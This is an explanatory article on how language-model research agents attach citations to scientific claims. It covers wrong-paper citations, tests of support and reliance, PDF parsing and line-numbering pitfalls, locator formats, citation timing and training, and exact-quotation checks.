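# How language-model agents cite scientific papers: tracing claims to lines, checking support and reporting when a paper has nothing usable

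## What it means to cite a passage for a claim

Language-model agents now search the scientific literature to answer questions, and they cite sources so that readers can check the answers. When asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, one agent reported that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91% and cited record 34407296 in PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers. That record is for an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine.

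*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) took this case from the logs of agents working on unsolved biomedical questions. The agent gave a roughly correct efficacy figure and named the right trial, but the identifier it cited pointed to a different paper. This is a wrong-paper citation, meaning a citation to a real paper that does not support the claim. In Jeong's audit, such citations were much more common than invented references. Under 1% of identifiers led nowhere, while 10.6% or 15.9% of the working ones led to the wrong paper, depending on which model judged them.

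### From a question to a cited answer

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Training stores what the model learns by adjusting numbers called parameters. A model can answer many questions from its parameters alone, but it can also cite a paper that doesn't exist, because a made-up title can be a plausible way to continue the text.

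An agent is a language model with tools, such as a search engine or a file reader, and some freedom to decide which to use next. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous research agent as a system that carries out at least one stage of research in which the system, not a human, selects the next action. This excludes a single prompt followed by a single reply. Retrieval fetches documents from outside the model and places their text in its input.

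Between the question and the cited answer, a typical agent goes through these steps:

1. It turns the question into search queries.
2. A search engine or index returns candidate papers.
3. Software converts the papers into plain text, sometimes with numbered lines.
4. The agent, or a second model working for it, extracts passages or writes summaries.
5. The agent writes notes from this material and marks the source of each note.
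6. It composes the answer from the notes and attaches citations.
7. In some systems a verifier, meaning a model or procedure that judges whether a passage supports a claim, checks the draft.

Citations can go wrong whenever one component of a system passes text to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source systems that write long cited reports from web searches, checking each component's output against its input. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that copies snippets out of one document at a time made mistakes on 3.8% of the sampled items, while the component that summarises all the documents returned for a query made mistakes on 62.0%. Some of the faulty sentences had no basis in the input. Others were accurate but relied on notes without a citation, or lost some or all of the citations they needed. A model did this grading and agreed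 with human labels on 76% of 50 test sentences, so the individual percentages are rough, but grading error is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Systems also differ in when they find their sources. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers and found that 58% of the approaches that draw on outside documents retrieve them before the model writes. In another 20% the user supplies the documents, and in 4% the model retrieves them while writing. The remaining 18% look for sources after the model has written its text, so their citations can't mean that the model based a sentence on the source it cites.

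### Four questions about one citation

An invented excerpt, four numbered lines from an imaginary machine-learning paper, will serve as the example:

> Line 41: "We trained a 125M-parameter model with a 2,000-step warm-up."
>
> Line 42: "Validation loss fell from 2.31 to 2.27 over three seeds."
>
> Line 43: "We did not test larger models."
>
> Line 44: "A longer warm-up may help further."

The model is small, with 125 million parameters. A warm-up is a period at the start of training when the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, rises gradually to its full value. Validation loss measures prediction error on text kept out of training, so lower is better. A seed fixes the random choices in one training run.

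Suppose an agent reads the excerpt and writes claim A, "A 2,000-step warm-up lowered the loss from 2.31 to 2.27 (lines 41–42)." A claim is one checkable statement in an agent's answer, and a citation is the link from the claim to a source or to a passage in it. The locator is the part of the citation that shows where to look, and it can be a page, a sentence number, a character range or a quotation. Claim A uses a line reference, a locator that identifies numbered lines in the text given to the model. An answer has traceability if the reader can go from the claim to the exact text it rests on and check it.

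Such a citation has to meet four conditions: the source exists, the location is correct, the passage supports the claim, and the model relied on the passage. Any of these can fail while the others hold. The first fails alone if, for example, the agent reads a real paper and reports it accurately with the right line numbers, but garbles the title so that the reference matches nothing. Location, support and reliance all hold for the text the agent read, but the reader can't confirm them. If the model made up the whole reference, there is no passage to locate or compare with the claim.

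Suppose the agent cites line 44 for claim A. The claim came from the paper, and the paper as a whole supports it, but line 44 is a remark about longer warm-ups and does not. A verdict on support therefore has to specify the unit of text. Much of the research uses large units, where this problem seldom comes up. Schreieder and colleagues found that 43% of the studies used evidence at the level of whole documents, 40% at the level of paragraphs and 12% at the level of sentences. A citation to an entire paper can hardly point to the wrong place, but the reader has to search the paper for the evidence.

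A citation can fail to support a claim even when everything else about it is correct. An agent might read the excerpt, cite lines 41–42 and write claim B: "Warm-up helps at 7 billion parameters." The source is real, the line numbers lead to the experiment the agent had in mind, and the agent did start from those lines, but the claim goes beyond what is written there.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often cited web pages exist but don't support the claim. It ran 14 models on 130 research questions and checked whether each cited link opened, whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether its contents supported the facts claimed. For GPT-5.4, every link worked and 93.7% of the pages were on topic, but only 47.7% of the citations passed the factual check. Part of that shortfall may come from the method. The judge was a model told to fail a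 citation when uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, which may not be how the writing model used it. The link test also can't distinguish a paywalled page from a missing one, since both fail.

An agent that checks whether a source supports a claim still needs to check that the source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for research agents for scoring how well a source supports a claim without verifying that the cited address exists.

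Reliance is the hardest of the four to see. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) illustrates this with a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital, and another mentions only its nightlife. The model may have taken the answer from the first document, or it may have known the answer from training and cited that document because it matched, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The printed answer is the same in both cases, so comparing the claim with the passage cannot distinguish them. If the model cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation lacks support as well as reliance. A model can also draw on a passage and still produce a statement that the passage does not contain.

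Even when a passage supports a claim, it can matter whether the model relied on that passage. Wallat and colleagues have law and medicine in mind, where the documents are complex enough that checking support is difficult, and where a reader may want to know that the answer came from the documents and not from the model's prior leanings. Reliance perhaps matters little to a reader who opens the source and understands it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, add an argument about fixing errors. In their terms, a corroborative attribution points to a source that supports an output, and a contributive attribution points to a training document that influenced it. A corroborating source can expose an error but does little to explain why the model made it. Their contributive sources are training data, whereas reliance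 concerns a passage in the model's input, but both are about what caused the output.

Evidence about causes has to come from the run itself, and outsiders often have no record of the run. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems and found that only 38% released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

The term "citation faithfulness" has more than one meaning in this area. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* uses it to mean support. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it. "Reliance" covers only the causal condition, so a model can rely on a passage and still misreport it.

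### When a passage supports a claim

The modern notion of support goes back to Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), who call it "attributable to identified sources" in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2023. Let *s* be a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once the time *t* is known, and let *P* be the parts of some body of text that the system supplies with *s*. Then *s* at time *t* is attributable to *P* if and only if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". The definition includes the time because a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true in some years and false in others.

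Most sentences in an answer depend on context for their meaning. In a conversation about Harrison's first solo album, "he was 25 years old" means that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Rashkin and colleagues use the linguists' term "explicature" for this filled-out version, and they apply the test to it rather than to the literal words. A sentence that nobody can interpret fails before anyone checks the source. Their annotators therefore first judged whether an output was interpretable without seeing the source, because it might have helped them fill the gaps charitably. Five people rated each item. A human judgment used as the standard for scoring a model or a verifier is called a gold label.

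Whether a claim is true does not affect whether it meets the definition. An accurate report of a mistaken paper qualifies, but a true statement does not if the cited passage doesn't contain it. Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to separate measures.

Claim A passes, but it depends on both lines 41 and 42, because line 41 contains no loss figure and line 42 does not mention the warm-up. It also depends on reading line 42 as a comparison between training with and without the warm-up, although by itself the line could describe the loss falling during training. The word "further" in line 44, two lines beyond the citation, favours the comparison. Judging whether a passage supports a claim therefore requires reading the passage in context.

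Lines 41–44 don't support claim B. Seven billion parameters is 56 times the size of the model in line 41, and according to line 43, no larger model was tested. B may well be true, and another paper may show it, but nobody could honestly write "according to lines 41–44" in front of it.

Claim C, "A longer warm-up helps", cites line 44. It does little more than drop the line's "may", so a check that counted shared words would probably accept it. But line 44 is the imaginary authors' guess about an experiment they did not report, and C presents it as a finding. Under the annotation instructions of Rashkin and colleagues, an output is "not fully attributable" if it is misleadingly worded, lacks important context or changes even slight details.

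Support is harder to judge when a claim has to be inferred from the passage. An agent could cite line 42 for the claim that the loss fell by about 1.7%, a figure that doesn't appear in the excerpt but follows from it by simple division. Rashkin and colleagues allow some reasoning of this kind. One of their examples adds the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) to get 558 minutes for *The Lord of the Rings*. They class it as difficult because the rater must also know that the three films make up the trilogy. The "generic hearer" of the definition is an idealisation, and real raters differ in what they know. This is a serious limitation for scientific papers, where an expert and a layman can fairly disagree about what follows from a sentence.

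Finally, suppose an agent is asked for the learning rate, which the excerpt does not give. The agent could fill in a common value from its parameters and might be right, but it would have no line to cite. It can instead abstain, declining to answer because the material does not settle the question, or make a report of absence, a statement that the source does not contain what was asked for. A report of absence is also a claim, and it is awkward to check because no single line supports it and the reader has to look through all the text it covers. Here the agent can correctly report that lines 41–44 give no learning rate, but a report that the paper gives none could be false, because the value might be in an appendix.

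The missing learning rate also makes the excerpt less useful. Actionable content is something in a paper that a reader can use as it stands for a given task, such as a value, a procedure or a tested change, together with the conditions needed to apply it. For someone training a model of about 125 million parameters, the setting in lines 41 and 42 is worth trying, but they cannot repeat the experiment exactly without the learning rate. For someone training a model of 7 billion parameters, the setting is only a suggestion, because nobody has tested it at that size.

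## Turning a paper into text an agent can search and number

The line numbers 41–44 in the invented excerpt come from a program that converted a paper into plain text and numbered the lines. Most papers reach an agent as PDFs, which mainly record where each character goes on the page. They often don't mark headings, table cells or the order of columns. A program called a parser has to infer these, and its mistakes carry over into every later reference.

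### From the page to a numbered line

Many papers have two columns. A parser that reads straight across the page joins each line in the left column to the one beside it in the right, so a line reference leads to words that don't appear together in the paper. Page headers and footnotes cause a smaller problem when the parser inserts them in the middle of a sentence.

Equations can be garbled because plain text has no raised characters. A learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ can come out as "3 × 10-4", or as "3 × 104" if the minus sign also disappears. A reference to that line still points to the right place, but the value there no longer matches the paper.

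Text extraction can also lose the boundaries between table cells. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, had this problem while building PaperQA2, an agent that answers questions from scientific papers. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) explain in *Journey to superhuman performance on scientific tasks* that the extraction library PyMuPDF separated neighbouring cells with a line break but also kept the line breaks inside cells, so its output didn't show where one cell ended and the next began. GROBID, a parser for scientific papers, marked each cell and row. In February 2024 the team checked 40 articles about genes that its system had written and found nine errors, including two from misread tables and one from a reference list that the system took for article text. After the team adopted GROBID and made other changes, outside evaluators faulted 23 of 171 statements, and the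 team traced none of the 23 to a table or a reference list.

The choice of parser did not seem to affect PaperQA2's score on multiple-choice questions about biology papers. Skarlinski and colleagues suggest this is because the questions draw on running text and captions rather than tables. A good score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent reads table rows correctly.

According to the README of the *PaperQA2* software, a model can write a synthetic caption for each image or table to make it easier to find. The software uses these captions only for searching and keeps them apart from the source text. Otherwise, an agent could cite a synthetic caption as if it came from the paper.

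In *MasterSet*, Ratul, Chen and colleagues (2026) document several parser failures. They were extracting citations from 153,373 papers on artificial intelligence, mainly with Nougat, a model that recognises text on the page and writes it out with its structure marked. Nougat sometimes renumbered the references in the order they appeared in the body. References 5 and 13 in the original could become 1 and 2, so a citation of number 13 in the text led to the wrong entry. The renumbered file looks consistent, so checking it without the original does not reveal the problem. An agent that follows a reference from such a file can arrive at a real but wrong paper.

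Nougat also misread digits in citation numbers. These errors usually made the lookup fail, so the pipeline lost the citation rather than assigning it to the wrong paper. No such check catches a misread digit in a result, such as 2.21 for 2.27. One plain-text conversion of the paper by Ratul and colleagues apparently corrupted their example of misread citation numbers, since it gives both the misread and the correct numbers as 10, 33, 22.

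Some papers label their references with letters and years, such as "DKS17". Nougat turned the citations in the body into plain numbers but left the labels in the reference list, so the citations no longer matched the references. More rarely, it omitted a whole section, such as the introduction. Ratul and colleagues note that this did not affect their matching of references. But a missing section would shift every later line number, and an agent could wrongly conclude that the paper lacks the omitted content.

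The pipeline sent 9,348 papers (6.09%) to GROBID because a check had flagged them for one of these problems. Another 55 were scanned images that neither parser could handle. Some renumbered files may have passed the checks, so the 6.09% is not an error rate.

After parsing, the software cuts the text into passages, usually called chunks, so that a search can return a small part of a paper. PaperQA2's developers tested chunks of up to 15,000 characters. In its simpler splitting method, neighbouring chunks share 750 characters, so a sentence near a boundary can appear in both. If the locator counts lines from the start of a chunk, that sentence has two correct line numbers. A cut can also separate a result from its limits. If a chunk ends at line 42 of the excerpt, a model that receives it can't tell from it that nobody tested larger models.

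Line numbers depend on where the software breaks the lines. The invented excerpt puts one sentence on each line. Suppose another tool starts the same paragraph at line 41 but allows at most 40 characters per line:

> Line 41: "We trained a 125M-parameter model with a"
>
> Line 42: "2,000-step warm-up. Validation loss fell"

Both loss values, 2.31 and 2.27, are now on line 43. Claim A's reference to lines 41–42 still leads to the right experiment but no longer includes them. In a real paper, the paragraph would probably also start on a different line, because the new width would have rewrapped the text before it.

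Revising a paper can also shift its line numbers. One sentence added to the introduction can move every later line, and it may be unclear which version an agent has. When Ratul and colleagues compared Semantic Scholar, a large index of papers, with the official proceedings of four conferences, they found 19,822 records that matched no main-conference paper. One recurring cause was duplicate records that confused preprints with published versions. An agent that takes the identifier from one version and the text from another can give a line number that is wrong in the version the reader opens.

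Page numbers are more stable, but they also depend on the file. A sample answer in the README cites pages 54–56 of a 2011 paper by Qian, Winfree and Bruck, which occupies pages 368–372 of *Nature*. The cited numbers must therefore refer to pages of a file, which presumably had the supplement attached.

### How agents choose what to read

Even a clean text is usually one of thousands, so an agent has to select. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, describe how PaperQA2 does it:

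1. The agent writes a keyword query, and a service such as Semantic Scholar returns candidate papers, 12 by default. The system skips papers whose full text it cannot obtain.
2. The software parses and splits the papers, then converts each chunk and the question into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. It keeps the 30 chunks closest to the question.
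3. A language model reads each of these chunks separately, summarises what bears on the question and scores its relevance out of ten.
4. Another call to a model writes the answer from the best summaries, usually 15, and cites the sources by page range.

The agent can repeat or reorder these steps. When asked about one amino acid in the fluorescent protein mSandy2, it began with a query so specific that it found only one paper and two pieces of evidence. It then searched more broadly and found two more papers and four relevant pieces. The agent can also look through the papers that a promising source cites or that cite it.

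The test was LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about recent biology papers. The answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally in only one paper. PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of all questions correctly, about the same as the 67.7% scored by people who had a doctorate or were studying for one. These people had about a week and were paid according to their results. On the questions each attempted, PaperQA2 was more accurate, with 85.2% correct compared with 73.8% for the people.

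Skarlinski and colleagues then removed parts of the system. Accuracy fell significantly when the steps ran in a fixed order, and also when the answering model received raw chunks instead of summaries. Summaries helped only if the model writing them was good enough. When GPT-3.5-Turbo or Llama 3 70B wrote them, accuracy was lower than with no summaries. The tests used models available in 2024, so this limit may matter less today.

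OpenScholar searches a fixed collection of 45 million open-access papers. It retrieves relevant passages, drafts an answer with citations and revises the draft using its own feedback. *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval augmented language models* (2026) tested it on ScholarQABench, a benchmark of 2,967 expert-written queries from computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. On a task that required combining several papers, the version with a small 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o by 6.1% in correctness and PaperQA2 by 5.5%. These comparisons are between whole systems, so the margins don't measure how much the self-feedback contributed.

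*IntrAgent* (Ma, Rao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a particular detail, such as the laser wavelength in an experiment, in a single paper that the user supplies. It first converts the PDF into text with marked headings, using the parser minerU. The parser gives sections and subsections the same heading level, so a language model has to infer which subsections belong to which sections. The model then uses the headings and the paper's structure to rank the sections by how likely they are to contain the answer. The agent reads them in that order and extracts relevant details, each linked to the sentence it came from. After each section, the model decides whether these details are enough to answer the question, and the agent reads on if they aren't.

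IntrAgent's accuracy was 13.2% higher than existing retrieval systems and research agents, averaged over seven underlying models on 315 questions from five fields. The experts who wrote the questions chose papers they already knew, only five per field. The benchmark scores only the answer, so a correct value taken from the wrong sentence would get full marks.

Stopping early saves reading, but the agent can miss a limitation, and the accuracy figure may not reflect the omission. An agent checking whether warm-up lowers the loss has its answer after line 42 of the excerpt. If the sentence about larger models were in a later section, the agent could stop before reaching it and report the result without its main limitation.

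### Summaries between the source and the answer

In PaperQA2, the model that writes the answer works only from summaries of the paper. Each summary is 200 to 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and is made from a chunk of about 2,250 tokens. The prompt includes a warning that the context "is only a summary" and may be inaccurate, but the model must still attach page ranges to its sentences. A reader can use a page range to find the original passage, but the range covers far more text than the part that supports the claim. If a summary had no page range or other locator, the model could only cite the whole paper or guess where the support was.

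A summary can keep the correct line numbers and still change the meaning of the text. For example, a summary of lines 41–44 could make the same mistake as claim C, and the answering model couldn't detect the error from anything it has seen.

Summaries led to another kind of error in the 40 gene articles from February 2024. In six of the nine errors, the answering model attached a finding to the wrong gene, apparently because the summary did not make clear which gene it was about. FutureHouse then stored the gene name with each summary and passed both on. Its later evaluation found this error in two of 171 statements, and Skarlinski and colleagues report a significant reduction. But the earlier count was per article and the later one per statement, so the two figures can't show how much the error rate fell.

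Hirsch and colleagues found something similar in AI-Q, where the component that summarised documents made far more mistakes than the one that copied snippets. IntrAgent avoids part of the problem by keeping the original sentence with each extracted detail, so that a later step or a reader can compare the two.

### Records that keep a locator checkable

For a line reference to remain checkable after the answer is finished, the system has to save more than the number. For claim A, the record could look like this:

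| What to store | Entry for claim A | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Document identifier | The paper's DOI or preprint number | Finding the paper |
| Version | Second revision of the preprint, with its date | Opening the same edition |
| Hash of the extracted text | A SHA-256 value | Detecting any change in the numbered text |
| Numbering rule | Parser and its version, one sentence per line, counting from the title | Rebuilding the line numbers |
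| Cited text | Lines 41 and 42, word for word | Finding the passage if the numbers have moved |

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice changing a single character gives a different code. If a reader extracts the paper again and gets the same hash, line 42 is still the same line. A different hash shows that something has changed, but not what or where, and the change may be as small as an extra space. The reader can then search for the cited text, so the exact words matter more than the line number. This search can work even after a change of parser, provided that the parser has not garbled the words.

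The PaperQA2 software keeps part of such a record. It identifies each search index by a hash of the current settings, so changing the chunk size creates a new index instead of mixing old passages with new ones. The hash does not cover the extracted text. According to the *PaperQA2* README, fixes in late 2025 included one for a fault that gave a paper's main text and its supplement the same document identifier. By default, a model infers each paper's title and DOI from its text, but users can supply them in a file instead.

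*Skill-Contracted Agents for Evidence-Aware Materials Literature Analysis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaAgent, a system that covers more than 300,000 papers on metallurgy. It saves the user's question, the rewritten search query, the retrieved snippets and references to the documents, and it logs every search attempt with its results. The agent selects the best attempt and answers only from that material, so a reader can see which text the model was given. The list of saved fields doesn't include a hash of the extracted text or a rule for numbering lines, so a reader has to use the snippet to locate the passage in the paper.

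*Large Knowledge Model* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a permanent store of the same name for many agents to share. A language model breaks each paper into claims, the premises behind them and the steps that connect them. It rewrites the claims so they make sense outside their original paragraph, and each one keeps a link to its source paper. The store holds about 1.4 billion claims. Adding a paper does not change the existing identifiers, so an agent can return to the same claim later.

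Rewriting on this scale introduces errors. In an audit of 3,904 items from 100 papers, Huang and colleagues confirmed hallucinations in 0.97%. Many of these attached a correct number to the wrong thing or reversed the direction of a result. Experts reviewed only the items that a model had flagged, so the true rate could be higher. Still, the structured versions seem to help agents cite. On ScholarQABench, a model that received them for the retrieved papers gained 5.3 and 5.1 points in two comparisons on citation F1, which combines the accuracy and completeness of citations.

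Each shared claim also has a SHA-256 identifier, computed from the rewritten claim rather than the passage in the paper. The hash can show whether the stored claim has changed, but not whether it misstated the paper or whether the result has since been corrected. Detecting a change in the paper would require a second hash, computed from the source passage, and detecting a bad rewrite would require keeping the passage itself.

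## How a model writes a reference to a place in the text

A record of lines 41 and 42 is useful only if the model picked the right lines. Language models have no built-in way to point at part of their input, so they can only write more text, such as a number or a copied phrase, which software has to match to the source. In *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) explain that this often goes wrong because models cannot reliably copy text or count.

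### Five forms of locator

Claim A's locator could take any of the forms below. The examples assume the excerpt is on page 3 and character positions count from zero at the start of line 41.

| Form | Locator for claim A | What the model must write | What a program can check | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line number | Lines 41–42 | Numbers printed in its input | The lines exist | A nearby line without the evidence |
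| Tagged sentence or passage | Sentences C41–C42 | Tags printed in its input | The tags exist | A sentence on the same topic that lacks the evidence |
| Page | Page 3 | A page number | The page exists | The reader has to search the whole page |
| Character range | Characters 0–117 | Two positions in the text | The range lies inside the text | A range that starts or stops mid-word |
| Verbatim quotation | "We trained a 125M-parameter model with a 2,000-step warm-up. Validation loss fell from 2.31 to 2.27 over three seeds." | An exact copy | The words occur in the source | Small changes in copying |

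Most of these checks are weak. If a paper has 600 lines, any line number up to 600 passes, even if the line is unrelated to the claim. The check on a quotation is stronger, because an invented sentence is very unlikely to appear in the paper word for word.

With both line numbers and sentence tags, software puts a label in front of each piece of text, and the model copies the label. A sentence tag covers a complete sentence, while a line may end in the middle of one. A tag can also cover a longer passage, which gives the model fewer labels to choose from but gives the reader more to read.

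Models handle character ranges poorly because they receive text as tokens and don't directly see how many characters each token contains. When Semin and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to mark names in a text by character position, it scored 27.7% on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. It scored 70.0% when software inserted the position before each word, and 81.7% when it copied out the names instead. The tests used tasks such as finding names or grammar errors, not citing papers, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the percentages. For claim A, a range that ended 20 characters early would cut off the second loss value, leaving "2.31 to 2."

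Copying is also unreliable because models tend to tidy the text. One test sentence contained the place name "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen, but the model wrote "Saint-Gaudens", and the search for that string failed. A quotation can also match in several places. If an abstract and a results section share a phrase, quoting it doesn't show which one the model used.

Some systems therefore require both an excerpt and line numbers. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had six models answer veterinary questions from PubMed articles. For each claim, the models had to give at least one short excerpt, followed by a source identifier and line numbers. If the excerpt is not on the cited lines, software can detect the mismatch without interpreting the text.

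### Citing while writing or afterwards

In generation-time citation, the model writes each claim together with its locator. In after-the-fact citation, the model finishes the answer first, and a second pass looks for passages to attach to it. For claim A, a model using the first method writes "(lines 41–42)" straight after the loss values. With the second method, the second pass searches the paper for lines that match the finished sentence. *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that a single pass is quicker but depends on the model following the citation format, while a second stage requires more computing.

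In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) used four datasets to compare adding citations while writing an answer with adding them afterwards. ALCE contains open questions with short source texts, and LongBench-Cite contains open questions with long ones. In REASONS, the task is to identify the paper that a scientific sentence should cite, and FEVER contains factual claims to verify. Some datasets suited only one approach, so the team adapted them. For ALCE, for example, it generated uncited draft answers to which citations could be added. For each approach, the team tested a plain prompt, a method with retrieval, a model with special training and a more elaborate method. All but one of these setups used the small model Llama-3.1-8B or a version of it.

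Two of the measures matter most here. Citation correctness combines the share of a system's citations that are right with the share of the right citations that it found. Coverage is the share of the reference citations that appear in the answer. The methods with retrieval are the easiest to compare:

| Dataset | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
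|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| LongBench-Cite | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
| REASONS | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| FEVER | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

Citing afterwards gave higher coverage on all four datasets, and citing while writing gave higher correctness on three of them, though the differences on REASONS were only about one point. The trade-off was largest on FEVER, where the elaborate method of citing while writing reached 94% correctness and 27% coverage, and the elaborate method of citing afterwards reached 77% correctness and 74% coverage. On ALCE, the elaborate method of citing afterwards was ahead on both measures.

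Retrieval often mattered more than the order of work. On FEVER, adding it to generation-time citation raised correctness from 27% to 77%.

Two annotators from a university library also checked 100 answers for each method and dataset. They found that the cited evidence backed every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. Fabricated citations, or citations to something outside the reference collection, appeared in 37% of the first group and 41% of the second. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses and citing while writing where precision matters most.

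There are reasons to be cautious about that advice. The definitions of coverage and recall are almost identical, yet the generation-time method with 27% coverage on FEVER had 88% recall, so it isn't clear what coverage measured. On ALCE, the plain prompt for citing afterwards scored 88% for correctness, versus 34% with retrieval, and the paper does not explain the difference. That prompt also asks for the answer and its citations in a single reply, which is hard to distinguish from citing while writing.

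Citing while writing can also make the answer worse. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2024) compared several methods using GLM-4. The best method that cited while writing scored 79.1 on citation F1, but its answers were only 79% as good as the model's answers without citations. The best method that added citations afterward scored 65.8 and left the answers unchanged.

### Training models to cite sentences

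LongCite trained models to give good answers and good citations in one pass. In earlier work on answering open questions, citations mostly pointed to whole web pages or to fixed chunks, which can start or end mid-sentence. LongCite numbers every sentence in the source, and the model cites a sentence or a range such as 6–8.

Writing thousands of training examples by hand would have been slow, so the team used after-the-fact citation to produce them:

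1. GLM-4 read a long document and wrote a question and an answer.
2. Software used each sentence of the answer to find related chunks of 128 tokens, and the model added citations to these chunks.
3. The model reread each cited chunk together with its neighbours and picked out the supporting sentences.
4. The software discarded examples in which fewer than 20% of the statements had a citation.

This produced 44,600 examples, with documents of up to 128,000 tokens. After training on them, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 72.0 on citation F1, compared with 65.6 for the much larger GPT-4o. Its citations were also shorter, averaging 85 tokens against 220. GPT-4o was also the judge, but human raters ranked three of the models in the same order as its scores did. GPT-4o was not one of those three.

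Training with citations also improved the answers. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 71.7 for correctness, while the same base model trained on the same questions and answers without citations scored 67.6. Examples that cited scattered single sentences gave much worse results than examples that cited continuous ranges. Zhang, Bai and colleagues think the disconnected sentence numbers were hard to learn from.

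### Citing part of a sentence

Citing a complete sentence can give the reader unnecessary text while still leaving out context needed to check the claim. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that answers "1981" when asked when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The sentence with the date also discusses pollution and coral bleaching, and it refers only to "the reef". A better citation leaves out that discussion and adds the earlier clause that names the Great Barrier Reef.

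Chen and colleagues labelled 800 examples by this standard. A single complete sentence was the right citation in only 15% of them. In 35%, the sentence contained irrelevant material, and in 50%, the reader needed several separate pieces of text. The team chose one of its sources because that source's questions require combining facts, so the 50% is not an estimate for scientific papers.

The team then trained small models on hand-labelled and machine-made examples. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's word overlap with the human citations from 0.40 to 0.65, while a LongCite model of the same size scored 0.53. LongCite learned to cite complete sentences, which lowers its score on this test.

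For claim A, a sub-sentence citation could join "a 2,000-step warm-up" from line 41 to "Validation loss fell from 2.31 to 2.27" from line 42. That is enough to check the claim as written, but it omits the model's size and the number of seeds, which a reader would want when deciding whether to use the result.

### Leaving the copying to software

A system can avoid copying errors by having the model choose a passage and letting software copy it. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, offers this as a feature called Citations. It works as follows:

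1. A developer sends documents along with a question and switches the feature on.
2. Software extracts the text from any PDFs and splits it into sentences. Developers can instead supply their own blocks of text, which the software leaves as they are.
3. The model reads the pieces and writes an answer, marking its sources in an internal format.
4. Software reads these marks, copies the cited text out of the document and returns it with its location.

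The location of the cited text is given as a character range for plain text, a page range for a PDF and a block range for content already split into blocks. In Anthropic's example, the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The answer "green" comes back with the first sentence and the character range 0–20, which the model did not have to write.

To get line references for claim A, a developer could send each line as a separate block. Blocks are numbered from zero and the end number is exclusive, so a reference to lines 41–42 would start at 40 and end at 42. A program that displayed those numbers unchanged would send the reader to lines 40–42.

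One version of the documentation for Anthropic's *Citations* feature says that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This is plausible because the software takes the text from the document itself. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) also claimed up to 15% better recall than most custom-built systems, and a customer reported that source hallucinations and formatting problems had fallen from 10% to 0%. These are the companies' own figures.

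Anthropic does not guarantee that every claim will have a citation, so a later version of the documentation advises developers who extract values from a document to check that each value has one. The feature also can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text, so it can't cite a result that appears only in a figure.

A valid pointer also doesn't mean that the passage supports the claim. The model still decides which sentences to mark and what to write about them. If it marked lines 41–42 for claim B, about 7 billion parameters, the software would return an exact copy of two lines that don't support the claim.

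A milder case appears in *Anthropic's new Citations API*, where Willison (2025) tries the feature on a blog post about language models. One claim in the output is that the "GPT-4 barrier" had been broken, with 18 organisations now ahead of the original GPT-4. The cited text confirms the number but begins "I'm relieved that this has changed completely", so a reader has to go back to an earlier sentence to find out what "this" is.

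Software can also force an exact copy while the model is writing. LogitMatch, a method by Semin and colleagues, lets the model begin a quotation only with a token from the source. The model must then either continue with the text that comes next in the source or close the quotation.

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested a similar restriction with two small models. The quotations were exact copies, but they overlapped only partly with the reference passages, scoring between 17 and 55 out of 100 across three datasets. Some of the low scores may be due to good passages that were missing from the reference set. Even so, the models were usually better at finding the right document than the right passage in it.

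### Checking a quotation against its source

When a model quotes the text word for word, a program can search for the quotation in the source. This exact-match check takes little enough computation to run on millions of quotations. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports a check of 5,427,588 quotations about plants and animals, of which 90.12% matched exactly.

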